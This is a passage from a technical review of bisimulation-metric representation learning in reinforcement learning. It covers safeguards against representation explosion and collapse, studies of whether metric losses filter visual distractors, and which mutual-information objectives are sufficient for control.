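‖z‖ ≤ c_R · (R_max − R_min) / (2(1 − c_T))

When the encoder or the transition model outputs a vector longer than the radius of the ball, the agent scales it down to that radius and keeps its direction. With rewards between 0 and 1, c_R = 1 and the common discount of 0.99, the radius is 50.

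The limit stops explosion but doesn't remove its cause. A model that stretches distances can still push the representations outwards until they reach the edge of the ball. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong report that sometimes all the representations had close to the maximum length, as would happen if only the limit were holding them back. The limit also doesn't prevent merging, since an encoder that outputs zeros for every input satisfies it.

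SimSR scales every representation to length 1, which rules out both explosion and the all-zero output. Total collapse is still possible because every observation can get the same unit vector. Zang and colleagues argue that this problem is negligible because the cosine distance from an observation to itself is zero, so two observations share a representation only if they have the same value. But this holds only for an encoder that matches the exact distances, and before the first reward the training targets pull all representations together. Observations with the same value can also need different representations, as cells 1 and 3 of the corridor do when the reward is in cell 2.

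A fixed length also limits the distances an encoder can express, which is why SimSR needed rescaled rewards on offline data. Fixing the length doesn't stabilise the rest of the agent. In some tasks, Zang and colleagues saw the critic's loss explode after a few iterations, so they switched from a squared error to a Huber penalty.

### An inverse model and a curiosity bonus

To prevent collapse when rewards are rare, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added two more terms to DBC. One is an inverse loss for continuous actions:

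L_inv = η_d · ‖a − â‖₁ / n

Here a is the actual action, â is the inverse model's guess, n is how many numbers make up an action, and η_d is a weight. The other is a curiosity bonus, which pays the agent for reaching places that its transition model predicts badly:

bonus = min(b, η_r · ‖predicted next representation − actual next representation‖² / 2m)

where m is the length of the representation, η_r is another weight and b is a ceiling, set to 0.1 in the smaller tasks. The agent adds the bonus to its ordinary reward, so the bonus also enters the metric loss. With a weight of 0.99 on the future, differences of up to 0.1 at every step allow distances of up to 10 before the agent has earned anything.

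The bonus depends on the representation it is supposed to protect. If the encoder already gives every observation the same vector, the model predicts that vector perfectly and the bonus is zero. The bonus can therefore help prevent a collapse but cannot reverse a complete one. The inverse loss can reverse a complete collapse, because the inverse model still predicts actions poorly when every observation has the same vector.

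However, the inverse loss does not fix the scale of the representation. If an encoder outputs a thousandth of the cell number, the inverse model can multiply its inputs by a thousand and predict every action just as well. The metric loss can therefore keep shrinking the representation with almost no increase in the inverse loss. One-step inverse models also allow some false merging, as with the encoder that outputs the cell number modulo 3.

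The penalty for collapse also depends on how much the actions vary. Ivashkov and colleagues note that with squared-error loss, the lowest possible value for a collapsed encoder equals the variance of the actions.

### The 2021 experiments on sparse rewards

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested these additions on the pole-balancing task with the narrowed reward range, using ten training runs per method. To imitate distractors, they appended random numbers to the observation, up to three times as many as the state contains. They scored the trained agents under the ordinary rule, which rewards any angle within 12 degrees.

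When the observations contained no random numbers, plain soft actor-critic solved the task, and DBC matched it once its representations had a length limit. When random numbers were added, soft actor-critic failed, but DBC with the length limit and the curiosity bonus still solved the task. At the highest noise level, only the two versions with both the limit and the bonus succeeded, and the one that also had an inverse model was slightly more stable. DBC with the limit alone failed at that level, but it did much better than any method without the limit.

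The second task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The agent receives a small penalty at every step and a large reward only at the top. No method without the curiosity bonus solved the task. DBC with the bonus but without the length limit was unstable and also failed. DBC with both succeeded, and adding the inverse model made learning faster and steadier. All methods performed poorly at the highest noise level, but DBC with all three additions was clearly the best.

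Echchahed and Castro describe the length limit as the remedy for explosion, and the bonus and inverse model as the remedy for collapse. This fits the theory, but the experiments only partly confirm it. On the pole task without noise, the limit alone fixed DBC even though rewards were sparse, which suggests that explosion was the main problem there. On Mountain Car the bonus was essential, but a bonus also helps an agent find the reward, so the scores cannot show whether it worked by separating representations or by improving exploration.

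On a third task, swinging up a pendulum with sparse rewards, the modified agent performed about as well as DBC. Both did much better than soft actor-critic when there were many distractors, so sparse rewards don't always make DBC fail.

The two pixel tasks were cheetah run and a sparse-reward version of cart-pole swing-up, each tested with and without natural video in the background, with five runs per method. The full combination did significantly better than DBC in all four settings. Compared with soft actor-critic, it was competitive on plain backgrounds, though slightly worse on cheetah run, and it learned a little faster with video. DBC made no progress on the sparse cart-pole task with video.

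The length limit probably contributed less here than on the pole task. The image encoder ends in layer normalization, which gives its 50-number output a length of about 7 before any learned scaling, and the limit at the usual weights is 50. The representations could reach that limit only if the layer learned to scale its output up about sevenfold, although the limit could still constrain the transition model's predictions. The pixel experiments tested only the full combination against DBC and soft actor-critic, so each part's contribution is unknown.

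The additions also slow each step and require tuning. On pixels, each environment step took about 0.07 seconds, compared with 0.05 for DBC and 0.03 for soft actor-critic. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had no principled way to choose the two weights and searched by hand. The chosen values ranged from 0.1 on the pendulum to 20 on Mountain Car.

### TEB: comparing predicted rewards

TEB, the method of Liang and colleagues, changes the reward term of the metric. A network predicts a Gaussian distribution over rewards for each observation and action. The metric loss then draws a sample r̂ from each of the two distributions and uses

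predicted reward gap = average of |r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ|

in place of the difference between the rewards the agent received. The samples nearly always differ, so the gap stays positive even when every real reward is zero.

Their theorem covers states in which no action earns a reward. It assumes that each prediction equals the true reward plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the same everywhere and independent between the two states. The difference between two predictions then has a standard deviation of √2 · σ. The average absolute value of a Gaussian with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

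predicted reward gap = √2 · σ · √(2/π) = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

Liang and colleagues conclude that the expected diameter is above zero and at most c_R/(1 − c_T) times this gap. Their proof uses "diameter" to mean the average distance between pairs, not the largest.

The proof shows that distances remain positive, but not that they are informative, because every pair of observations has the same gap. Call this gap g and set c_R to 1. A distance of g/(1 − c_T) for every pair then solves the metric's equation exactly, because moving probability costs the same whatever the destination:

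g + c_T · g/(1 − c_T) = g/(1 − c_T)

An encoder that outputs 50 numbers could not match this solution, because it can place at most 51 pictures at equal distances from one another, and the corridor has 600. Training would push pictures of the same cell apart as strongly as pictures of different cells, while filtering should bring pictures of the same cell together.

The guaranteed distance can also be tiny. If the agent has seen only zero rewards, the predictor's loss is lowest with a mean of zero and the smallest permitted σ, 0.0001. At TEB's discount of 0.97, the resulting distance is about 0.004.

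Other parts of the method can be used to distinguish states, most directly the predicted mean. Liang and colleagues train the predictor on the discounted sum of several rewards instead of the immediate reward. In the corridor, with sums over three steps and a policy that always goes right, the targets are 2.71 for cell 5, 1.71 for cell 4, 0.81 for cell 3 and 0 for the rest. Cells 3 and 4 earn the same immediate reward, but their predicted means differ by 0.9. An accurate predictor also gives two pictures of the same cell the same mean, so the means contain the information that the noise lacks.

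This works only after the agent has found a reward. Before that, TEB relies on an exploration bonus, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which encourages the agent to move towards unusual observations. Φ measures how far an observation's predicted reward and predicted next representation are from the average of a training batch. The critic has to predict the bonus too, which gives the encoder a training signal even when ordinary rewards are all zero. But like the curiosity bonus, this bonus becomes uninformative if the representation collapses completely.

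Liang and colleagues prove that adding the bonus does not change which policy is optimal. The proof assumes Φ is a fixed function of the state, but the Φ they compute also depends on the action and changes as the networks train, so the guarantee doesn't fully cover their agent.

### What the TEB results support

Liang and colleagues tested TEB on six image-based robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark with sparse rewards and visual distractions, using three training runs per method. The table gives the best success rates (%) for TEB, RAP and the inverse-model curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues.

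| Task | TEB | RAP | Pathak's curiosity method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out of hole | 93.1 | 50.2 | 76.1 |
| Pick and place | 98.2 | 77.6 | 95.5 |
| Push back | 98.4 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| Box close | 96.8 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Stick pull | 87.8 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
| Coffee push | 91.7 | 79.1 | 87.0 |

TEB did best on five of the six tasks. The curiosity method, which has no bisimulation metric, beat RAP on every task except push back, so exploration accounts for much of the difficulty. TEB's bonus needed tuning, with a weight of 0.05 on stick pull, 10 on push back and 1 on the other tasks.

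In an ablation on three tasks, TEB's representation loss and its bonus each improved results, except on box close. Adding the representation loss to two other exploration methods also improved their results. In a test without any bonus, using predicted rewards worked significantly better than using real ones on most of the three tasks tested.

That last result comes closest to testing the theorem, but the two versions differ in more than noise. Predicted rewards cover several steps, and the network can assign a positive reward to an observation that merely resembles a rewarded one. A version that uses the predicted mean without sampling would show whether the noise helps. If it performed as well as TEB, the theorem would explain little of the gain.

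The other benchmark, Maze2D, measured how much of a maze an agent visits in 100,000 steps without rewards, over ten runs. TEB covered 87 per cent of one square maze, compared with 71 per cent for the best alternative, but only 47 per cent of a maze with a bottleneck, compared with 46 per cent. The agent received its exact position instead of images, and Liang and colleagues did not train it with a bisimulation loss. The maze results are therefore evidence for the exploration bonus, but not evidence about collapse.

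### Penalties that force representations to spread

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun designed a more direct safeguard for still images, *VICReg* (2021), which penalises a batch of representations for varying too little. Besides a term that pulls two altered copies of the same image together, it has a variance penalty and a covariance penalty. For representations with D outputs, these are

variance penalty = average over outputs j of max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + ε))

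covariance penalty = (1/D) · sum over all i ≠ j of Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)²

where ε is 0.0001. The first requires each output to have a standard deviation of about 1 or more. The second requires different outputs to be uncorrelated, so that they cannot all be copies of one. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) uses the same two penalties as its starting point, and *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* combined them with a self-prediction loss.

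Take a batch of four corridor pictures, showing cells 3 and 4 by day and by night, and an encoder with two outputs. Code the cell as −1 or 1, and the time of day likewise. The penalties are:

| First output | Second output | Variance penalty | Covariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 0.99 | 0 |
| Cell | Constant | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cell | Cell | 0 | 1.78 |
| Time of day | Time of day | 0 | 1.78 |
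| Cell | Time of day | 0 | 0 |

The penalties detect total and dimensional collapse. But only the encoder that records both the cell and the time of day gets a perfect score, and an encoder that records only the time of day scores as well as one that records only the cell.

The full corridor has the same problem, because six cells allow at most five outputs that vary and are uncorrelated with one another. An encoder with 50 outputs can reach zero penalty only if the other 45 depend on the background. A metric loss opposes this by pulling the encodings of pictures of the same cell together, so the result depends on the weights of the two losses.

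This conflict arises in *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small encoder on top of a frozen image network, using a self-prediction loss and a metric loss with no reward gap. By the diameter bound, a bisimulation metric without rewards is zero everywhere, so a constant encoder satisfies both losses perfectly and only the spread penalty opposes collapse.

After 50 epochs with the standard penalties, the encoder still separated pictures of the same maze position by background. The difference lay mostly along the first principal component, the direction in which the representations vary most. Toso and colleagues then stopped requiring variance along that component and kept the requirement for the others:

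penalty = average over i ≥ 2 of max(0, σ_min − √(λᵢ + ε))²

where λᵢ is the variance along component i and σ_min is the required standard deviation. By epoch 90, pictures of the same position lay closer together. The encoder had also trained for 40 more epochs by then, so the new penalty may not deserve all the credit.

The change relies on the background being the largest source of variation, which Toso and colleagues observed for three pretrained image networks in their maze. If the agent's position varied most, the penalty would exempt the position and protect the background. If the principal components are computed from the current batch, as in their formula, they are uncorrelated by construction, so the covariance term adds nothing.

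In the maze, the full method succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts on the familiar background, about the same as the 80 per cent of DINO-WM, which plans directly with the frozen features. Averaged over five changes of background or added distractors, DINO-WM lost 21.5 per cent of its success rate and the full method lost none. In a block-pushing task with only 1,000 training samples, the full method lost 7.8 per cent and DINO-WM lost 47.6 per cent, but the full method had a lower success rate on the familiar background, 36 per cent compared with 48. When the method started without a pretrained network, most of its benefit in the maze disappeared and its average loss rose to 29.4 per cent.

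Recent work often uses an inverse model alongside a spread penalty or in place of one. *World Models for Cross-Machine CNC Transfer under Partial Sensor Overlap* (2026) describes a test with EB-JEPA, a software library for self-predictive models. On a navigation task with randomly placed walls, removing the inverse loss reduced planning success from 97 to 1 per cent, even with the variance and covariance penalties still in place. A likely reason is that the walls don't move during an episode, so an encoder can vary its output by encoding only the wall layout and ignoring the agent.

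Increasing the weight of the penalty may not help either. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports that a model with LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty stayed collapsed at both a third and three times the default weight. It proposes adding an inverse model, which increases the number of parameters by less than 1 per cent. The agent discards the inverse model after training, so it adds no computation during planning. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) replaced the Gaussian penalty in LeWorldModel with an inverse model and scored 75.3 per cent, clearly better than with the penalty. Ivashkov and colleagues had found a large difference on only one of four tasks, so the size of the advantage varies with the task and the data.

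### Measuring which failure a safeguard stopped

*AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out that most safeguards work on global statistics such as variance, rank and covariance, which can look healthy even when a representation has lost information about the dynamics. In a simulator, researchers can run a more specific check by placing the robot in a chosen state, changing only the background, and measuring the distances between the representations of the resulting images. They should divide these distances by the average distance in a batch, unless that average is close to zero, so that a change of scale is not mistaken for a change of content.

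| Failure | Length | Rank | Different states, same background | Same state, different backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Keeps growing | May look normal | Grows before rescaling | May grow before rescaling |
| Total collapse | Any fixed value | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Dimensional collapse | May look normal | Low for the task | Small for some pairs | Varies |
| False merging | May look normal | May look normal | Zero for some pairs that need different actions | Varies |
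| Background kept alongside the state | May look normal | Often high | Above zero | Above zero |
| Background kept instead of the state | May look normal | Often high | Zero | Above zero |

Subtracting the average representation before measuring rank gives a constant encoder a rank of zero. Interpreting rank requires a reference point for each task. For example, an encoder that keeps only the corridor's cells can have a rank of at most 5, so a rank of 50 would be a warning in that task. Interpreting vector length also requires a reference point, because a limit on length can hold it steady while the model continues to stretch distances. Recording how often the agent shortens a vector to meet the limit would reveal this.

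To rank the safeguards fairly, researchers would add them to the same agent, with the same encoder and the same amount of tuning. Equal tuning matters because the best published weights differ by factors of 200 between tasks. The five safeguards to compare are the length limit, the inverse loss, the curiosity bonus, TEB's predicted rewards, and the variance and covariance penalties. Testing the agent with no safeguards, each one alone, every combination of four, and all five would take 12 versions.

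The first stage should train every version on the same recorded steps, so that none can benefit from better exploration. Each version should be trained once with the rewards included and once with them set to zero. In the second stage, each agent would collect its own data, which would show how much the bonuses help by leading agents to rewards. Both stages need at least a plain background, a looping video and a still picture that changes only between episodes, because a spread penalty may look harmless until there is a predictable background to encode. TEB's predictor should be tested with and without the sampled noise.

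The second stage requires 720 runs to test 12 versions with two kinds of reward, three backgrounds and ten runs per combination, not counting the extra form of TEB. At the 0.05 seconds per step that DBC took in 2021, a million steps per run would take about 10,000 hours of computing in total. The first stage needs much less computing because it requires no simulation during training, and it could rule out any safeguard that leaves known states merged before the second stage begins.

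## Does the bisimulation loss itself filter out distractions?

Under the full bisimulation metric, two pictures of the same corridor cell have distance zero, whatever video plays in the background. This is the main argument for training an encoder with a metric loss. In practice, several losses train the encoder at once, and any of them might be removing the background. Self-prediction is the obvious alternative explanation, since most bisimulation agents use it too. In 2025 Luo and colleagues tried to find out how much of the filtering comes from the metric loss.

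### Why high scores could not settle the question

Earlier studies mostly measured the agent's return. A high return with a video in the background may mean that the encoder filtered out the video, or that the policy learned to ignore it. The metric loss can also speed up learning in ways unrelated to filtering, as MICo did on plain backgrounds. Some papers plotted the representations in two dimensions and checked by eye whether images of the same state lay close together, but Luo and colleagues note that such plots may not be statistically significant.

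The metric loss was also not the only difference between these agents and the ones they were compared with. DBC predicts rewards and its own next representation, while SimSR uses self-prediction and scales every representation to length 1. In most tests, the agent trained with greyscale videos in the background and was evaluated with new ones, so its score depended on both how well it learned despite a distracting background and how well it coped with an unfamiliar one.

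Some researchers already had doubts. Luo and colleagues recount that in 2021, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues compared methods on Atari games and six Control Suite tasks with distractors. A simple agent with reward prediction and self-prediction outperformed DBC. The team included Amy Zhang, DBC's first author. In 2022, Li, Shang and colleagues found that a loss similar to self-prediction helped agents on plain backgrounds, but less than data augmentation did. The two studies also reported inconsistent results for the same algorithms.

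### The denoising factor

To measure filtering directly, Luo and colleagues compare two average distances between representations. They start from an observation that the agent meets under its current policy. The positive score is the average distance to other pictures of the same task state with randomly chosen backgrounds. The negative score is the average distance to other observations drawn independently from those the agent meets. Then

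denoising factor = (negative score − positive score) / (negative score + positive score)

The factor is 1 if changing the background never changes the representation. It is 0 if the representations of two pictures of the same state are as far apart, on average, as those of two random pictures.

An example has four equally likely corridor pictures, which show cells 3 and 4, each by day and by night. One bit encodes the cell and another encodes the time of day.

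| What the encoder outputs | Positive score | Negative score | Denoising factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| The cell, and the time of day scaled down to a tenth | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| The cell and the time of day | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| The time of day | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The same vector always | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

In the third row, for example, two pictures of the same cell differ in time of day half the time, which gives a positive score of 0.5. Two random pictures differ in one respect half the time and in both a quarter of the time, so the negative score is 0.5 · 1 + 0.25 · √2 ≈ 0.85.

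The denoising factor is undefined for a totally collapsed encoder, because both scores are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. But an almost collapsed encoder that outputs a millionth of the cell number has a perfect factor of 1, because rescaling all distances leaves the ratio unchanged. An encoder can also have a factor of 1 despite false merging. In the full corridor, one that records only whether the agent is in cell 5 does, although it merges the other five cells. A high factor is evidence that the encoder has removed the background, but the encoder may also have lost part of the task state.

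The factor also depends on the policy. If the agent stays in cell 5, every observation shows the same cell, so the positive and negative scores are equal. An encoder that outputs the cell and the time of day then has a factor of 0, even though the encoder hasn't changed. This makes it hard to use the factor to compare agents that behave differently.

### Seven agents and 370 test conditions

Luo and colleagues tested five agents with a metric loss: DBC, DBC with the length limit of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, MICo, SimSR and RAP. They compared these with plain soft actor-critic and with DeepMDP, which adds reward prediction and self-prediction but no metric loss. To keep the comparison focused, they left out the curiosity bonus and inverse model that normally accompany the length limit, and gave SimSR one transition model instead of an ensemble.

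The agents learned 20 Control Suite tasks from positions and speeds and 14 from images, for about two million steps. Each of the 370 conditions combined a task with a type of distraction:

- 200 added random numbers to the positions and speeds, varying either how many there were or how large they were.
- 30 also multiplied the whole observation by a random matrix, so that every number the agent received mixed state and noise.
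- 84 used images with six types of background: plain, grey or coloured stills, grey or coloured video, and random pixel noise.
- 56 tested image-based agents on backgrounds they had not seen in training.

Each condition had 12 training runs with positions and speeds as input and five with images. The background filled between 92.6 and 99.7 per cent of the image, depending on the task.

The table averages the published scores over the 14 image tasks, for four of the backgrounds seen in training.

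| Agent | Plain | Grey video | Coloured video | Random pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DBC with length limit | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |
| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |

Grey video backgrounds lowered soft actor-critic's average score by only 3 per cent, so a metric loss had very little to improve. The drop was also small on grey videos it had not seen in training. DBC, which was designed to ignore such backgrounds, lost 44 per cent.

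RAP had the highest average on five of the six backgrounds, including both kinds of still picture, but this is weak evidence for metric learning because one task accounts for much of its lead. On the easy version of the reacher task, in which a two-jointed arm must reach a target, RAP scored at least 930 with every background, while no other agent averaged more than 681. Without that task, MICo would have the highest average with grey video, at 747 to RAP's 707.

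RAP's settings are a bigger problem. It uses a version of MICo's distance formula, and the released code sets β, the weight on the angle between two representations, to one millionth. The angle is the only part of the formula that depends on how the two vectors compare, so the metric loss can barely push the representations of two images apart or pull them together. According to Luo and colleagues, this setting "actually almost disables metric learning". Two other differences might each explain RAP's scores: it outputs 100 numbers instead of 50, and it has an additional reward model that trains the encoder.

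Two pairs of agents allow a cleaner comparison. The first is soft actor-critic and MICo, which adds a metric loss and no other loss. MICo scored 29 to 55 points higher on all four backgrounds in the table. The gain was 32 points on plain backgrounds, where there was nothing to filter, and 55 with grey video. About two thirds of the grey-video gain came from one task, swinging up a pendulum, where soft actor-critic's results varied widely between runs. If MICo's metric loss helps with filtering, the effect on the score is small.

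DBC adds its metric loss to the same reward-prediction and self-prediction losses that DeepMDP uses. It scored 145 to 373 points lower than DeepMDP on every background in the table, so the metric loss was clearly harmful, at least with the settings used. The metric loss also slowed training. Each DBC update took about twice as long as a soft actor-critic update, while each DeepMDP update took 1.44 times as long.

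### The effect of normalization

SimSR was the best agent on most tasks that used positions and speeds as input. When the noise was largest (32 random numbers with a standard deviation of 8), it scored highest on all 20 tasks and averaged 843. DBC with the length limit came second with 642, and plain DBC came last with 304. The top two were the only agents that controlled the length of their representations. The image encoders of the other five ended in layer normalization, but their encoders for positions and speeds did not.

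Luo and colleagues therefore added layer normalization to every agent and repeated six of the tasks with the largest noise. The table shows the scores for making a four-legged robot run and the averages over all six tasks.

| Agent | Quadruped run, without | Quadruped run, with | Six-task average, without | Six-task average, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 234 | 484 | 435 | 546 |
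| DeepMDP | 381 | 891 | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 220 | 291 | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with length limit | 433 | 510 | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 418 | 467 | 411 | 516 |
| SimSR | 847 | 833 | 776 | 772 |
| RAP | 441 | 687 | 399 | 491 |

Layer normalization more than doubled DeepMDP's average and brought it level with SimSR, although DeepMDP has no metric loss. On quadruped run, DeepMDP's score rose from 381 to 891, compared with 847 for the original SimSR. Layer normalization probably helps because it stops the encoder from shrinking its output to reduce the self-prediction loss. It helped much less with MICo, which has no self-prediction loss. MICo also scored slightly below soft actor-critic in this test, so its small advantage on images did not carry over.

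Luo and colleagues also tested SimSR without self-prediction, using its basic version, whose metric loss does not need the transition model. They concluded that self-prediction was crucial to SimSR's success on these tasks. This result and DeepMDP's improvement suggest that SimSR's lead came mostly from self-prediction and normalization.

### Training an encoder on the metric loss alone

Scores still depend on the whole agent. To test the metric loss by itself, Luo and colleagues trained two encoders side by side. An ordinary soft actor-critic agent used the first to choose its actions and collect data. The second learned from the same data through the metric loss alone and had no influence on the agent. If the method needed a transition model, the researchers trained one on the second encoder's output but did not let its errors change the encoder.

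In this isolated setting, the same kind of agent collects the data for every method, which avoids the problem of comparing different policies. Other losses can also train the second encoder, so the researchers could compare the metric loss with self-prediction directly. They drew their conclusions from the six tasks in the normalization test, where the agent received positions and speeds mixed with random numbers.

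The metric losses removed some noise on their own, but self-prediction alone generally gave a higher denoising factor. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction made little difference. Layer normalization greatly improved encoders trained with self-prediction but only slightly improved those trained with a metric loss. When the researchers trained the second encoder with both self-prediction and a metric loss, the denoising factor was generally no higher than with self-prediction alone. MICo's denoising factor stayed relatively low, which fits its definition, because MICo can assign a positive distance to two pictures of the same state.

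This is the most direct evidence against the metric loss, but the type of noise tested favours self-prediction. Self-prediction discourages an encoder from keeping numbers that change at random, but not from keeping a looping video. With a video background, a metric loss still pulls two pictures of the same state together, provided the policy ignores the video. So the isolated results on random numbers do not show which loss would do better with video.

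The answer might be different for images, where replacing plain backgrounds with coloured video lowered DeepMDP's average score from 699 to 560 but MICo's only from 707 to 695. Soft actor-critic, which has neither DeepMDP's self-prediction loss nor MICo's metric loss, also fell only from 675 to 645. The gap between DeepMDP and MICo may therefore mean that self-prediction hurt performance with coloured video, not that the metric loss filtered the video out.

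The isolated test also did not measure whether the second encoder would be useful to an agent. The denoising factor can miss false merging, so an encoder trained with self-prediction might have had a high factor partly because it discarded some of the robot's state. DeepMDP's high scores with layer normalization make this less worrying, but the critic's loss also trained that agent's encoder.

### How far the criticism reaches

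Supporters of bisimulation can accept these results and still argue that the metric is the right target but the agents approximate it poorly. None of the five agents estimates the full metric, for example. *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations* (Albers, Suau de Castro and Oliehoek, 2021) offers some independent support for this argument. It defines an ideal representation as one whose distances are proportional to a bisimulation metric. In its experiments, representations closer to the ideal seemed to generalise better to new values of irrelevant features and to changed dynamics. No agent learned the exact ideal, and how close it came depended on network size and how the state was encoded.

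This supports bisimulation as a description of what a good encoder should do, but it does not show that current metric losses produce such an encoder.

A second objection, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge, is that they studied continuous control, mainly locomotion, with soft actor-critic as the only base algorithm. Many locomotion rewards are dense, so the critic's loss alone gives the encoder plenty of information about what matters. A metric loss might contribute more in other kinds of task, such as manipulation or games. Sparse rewards alone are unlikely to make it more useful, because they shrink the distances it is trained to match. In the sparse-reward version of cart-pole swing-up with grey video, soft actor-critic scored 651, MICo scored 802, and the other four metric agents scored between 0 and 490. Liang and colleagues later reported better results on sparse-reward robot-arm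 tasks by comparing predicted rewards, but success rates don't show whether the metric loss removed the distractions.

Better distances might also change the outcome. Roh and colleagues, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues, both raised scores by changing the distances in existing agents, which is consistent with the 2025 study's finding that design choices matter. But the gains came mainly on plain backgrounds, so they provide little evidence about filtering.

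Other recent work keeps parts of the theory but drops the attempt to match a bisimulation distance. *SAVGO* (2026) cites the 2025 study for the importance of design choices and arranges pairs of states and actions by their value instead of learning a full behavioural metric. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* aims at the bisimulation relation itself, and its authors call distance metrics brittle and sensitive to their settings. Their method, VIBES, trains the encoder to predict rewards and to maximise the average of

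log P(z′ | z, a) − log P(z′ | full history)

where z and z′ are the current and next representations. Two networks estimate these probabilities, one from the current representation and action, and the other from everything the agent has seen and done. If the encoder has merged two cells that lead to different places, the network with the full history predicts better and the expression is negative. If the current representation contains everything needed to predict the next one, the two networks do equally well and the expression is zero.

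The paper proves that, when exact prediction is possible and the data cover every case, the best encoders define a bisimulation relation. It also states that this does not remove distractors, because an encoder that keeps the whole history satisfies the same conditions. In the corridor, the expression is zero whether or not the encoder keeps the video. The pressure to drop the video comes from a bottleneck in which each representation is a unit vector with a small amount of random noise added, which limits how much information it can carry.

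In the VIBES paper's comparison on the Distracting Control Suite, VIBES had the highest average return without using image augmentation. Nearest-neighbour tests indicated that its representations tracked the robot's state rather than the background. This is good evidence that an agent can filter distractions without matching distances. It does not show that a metric loss would add nothing, because the comparison was between whole agents.

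### An experiment that could decide

The dispute has continued partly because every test of a metric loss also tests an estimate of the metric. In a simulator, researchers could separate the two by computing nearly exact on-policy distances from paired runs of a deterministic policy that acts on the robot's true position and speed. The background doesn't affect this policy's actions, so the true distance between two images of the same state against different backgrounds is zero.

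They could then train five identical encoders with layer normalization on the same recorded images. One would learn from self-prediction and reward prediction, one from a metric loss with estimated distances, and one from the exact distances. The other two would combine the prediction losses with one kind of distance each. None of the encoders would receive gradients from a critic. The backgrounds should include random pixel noise, a looping coloured video and a still picture that changes only between episodes.

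The denoising factor would measure how much of the background remained in the representation. To detect false merging, the researchers should also measure how well a small network can recover the robot's position and speed from the representation. They should then train a new agent on each frozen encoder, because even exact on-policy distances can merge states that need different actions.

If the exact distances filtered out the video and the estimated ones did not, the approximation would be at fault, and work on better distances would be worthwhile. If adding the exact distances to the prediction losses improved neither the filtering nor the new agent's score, there would be no reason to expect better estimates to help. The theory predicts little difference with random pixel noise, which self-prediction already tends to discard, so the looping video and the still pictures are most likely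 to distinguish between the two views.

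## Should reward or control decide what is irrelevant?

Measuring how much noise an encoder removes requires deciding what counts as noise. The decision is easy for a background video, because the video affects neither the rewards nor the robot. Reward and control lead to different decisions about things the agent can change without affecting its reward, and about things that affect its reward but are outside its control.

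Suppose the corridor contains a lamp, and the agent has a third action, pressing a switch that turns the lamp on or off. Each step in cell 5 still gives a reward of 1. Bisimulation merges the lit and unlit versions of every cell, because the lamp affects neither reward nor movement. Then the task changes, and cell 5 gives a reward only while the lamp is on. If the lamp is equally likely to start on or off, an agent that starts in cell 5 and sees the lamp can expect a return of 9.5, the average of 10 if the lamp is already on and 9 if the agent has to press the switch first. An agent that acts on the old encoder's output can expect at most 5, because it cannot tell whether pressing the switch will turn the lamp on or off. An encoder trained with an inverse model would have kept information about whether the lamp is on in cell 5, because only the lamp distinguishes pressing the switch from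 walking into the wall there.

Suppose a traffic light between cells 4 and 5 replaces the lamp. It is red or green with equal probability at every step, and crossing to cell 5 on red brings a penalty of 20. An agent that sees the light crosses on green, and on red it steps back and tries again. From cell 4 this is worth 7.56 on average. An agent that cannot see the light would incur an average penalty of 10 to gain 9, so its best policy is never to cross, which gives it a return of 0. An inverse model does not need to encode the light, because the light's colour does not change where a step leads. Bisimulation keeps the light only if the agent's data include the penalties.

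Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warned in 2021 that removing information that seems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in unseen situations, for example in mission-critical systems. They were writing about their own bisimulation method, but control-based encoders carry the same risk, as the traffic light example shows.

### Which objectives are enough for control

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) asked which training objectives preserve enough information for any later task. They call a representation sufficient for a set of reward functions if it merges two states only when every action has the same optimal value in both, for every reward function in the set. With a sufficient representation, Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning action values, converges to the optimal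 policy. An objective is sufficient if every encoder that maximises it produces a sufficient representation.

They compared three objectives based on mutual information. I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. With z and z′ as the current and next representations and a as the action, the objectives are:

- **Forward information:** I(z′; z, a)
- **State-only information:** I(z′; z)
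- **Inverse information:** I(a; z′ | z)

Forward information is the uncertainty about z′ minus the uncertainty that remains given z and a. A constant encoder scores zero, so maximizing forward information encourages prediction without allowing total collapse. State-only information leaves out the action, as many contrastive methods do. Inverse models are trained to maximize inverse information.

Only forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends on the state. The full state has the most forward information possible, and an encoder that has as much has lost nothing that helps predict later states, and therefore later rewards. Two states with the same representation must then have the same expected return after each action. The proof assumes that the data cover all states and actions.

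State-only information is insufficient in a four-state example that works like the two rooms with doors to a kitchen and a garden. If the agent acts at random, an encoder can merge the two rooms without losing any of this information. When only one destination gives a reward, the agent can then no longer tell which action leads there, and its return falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

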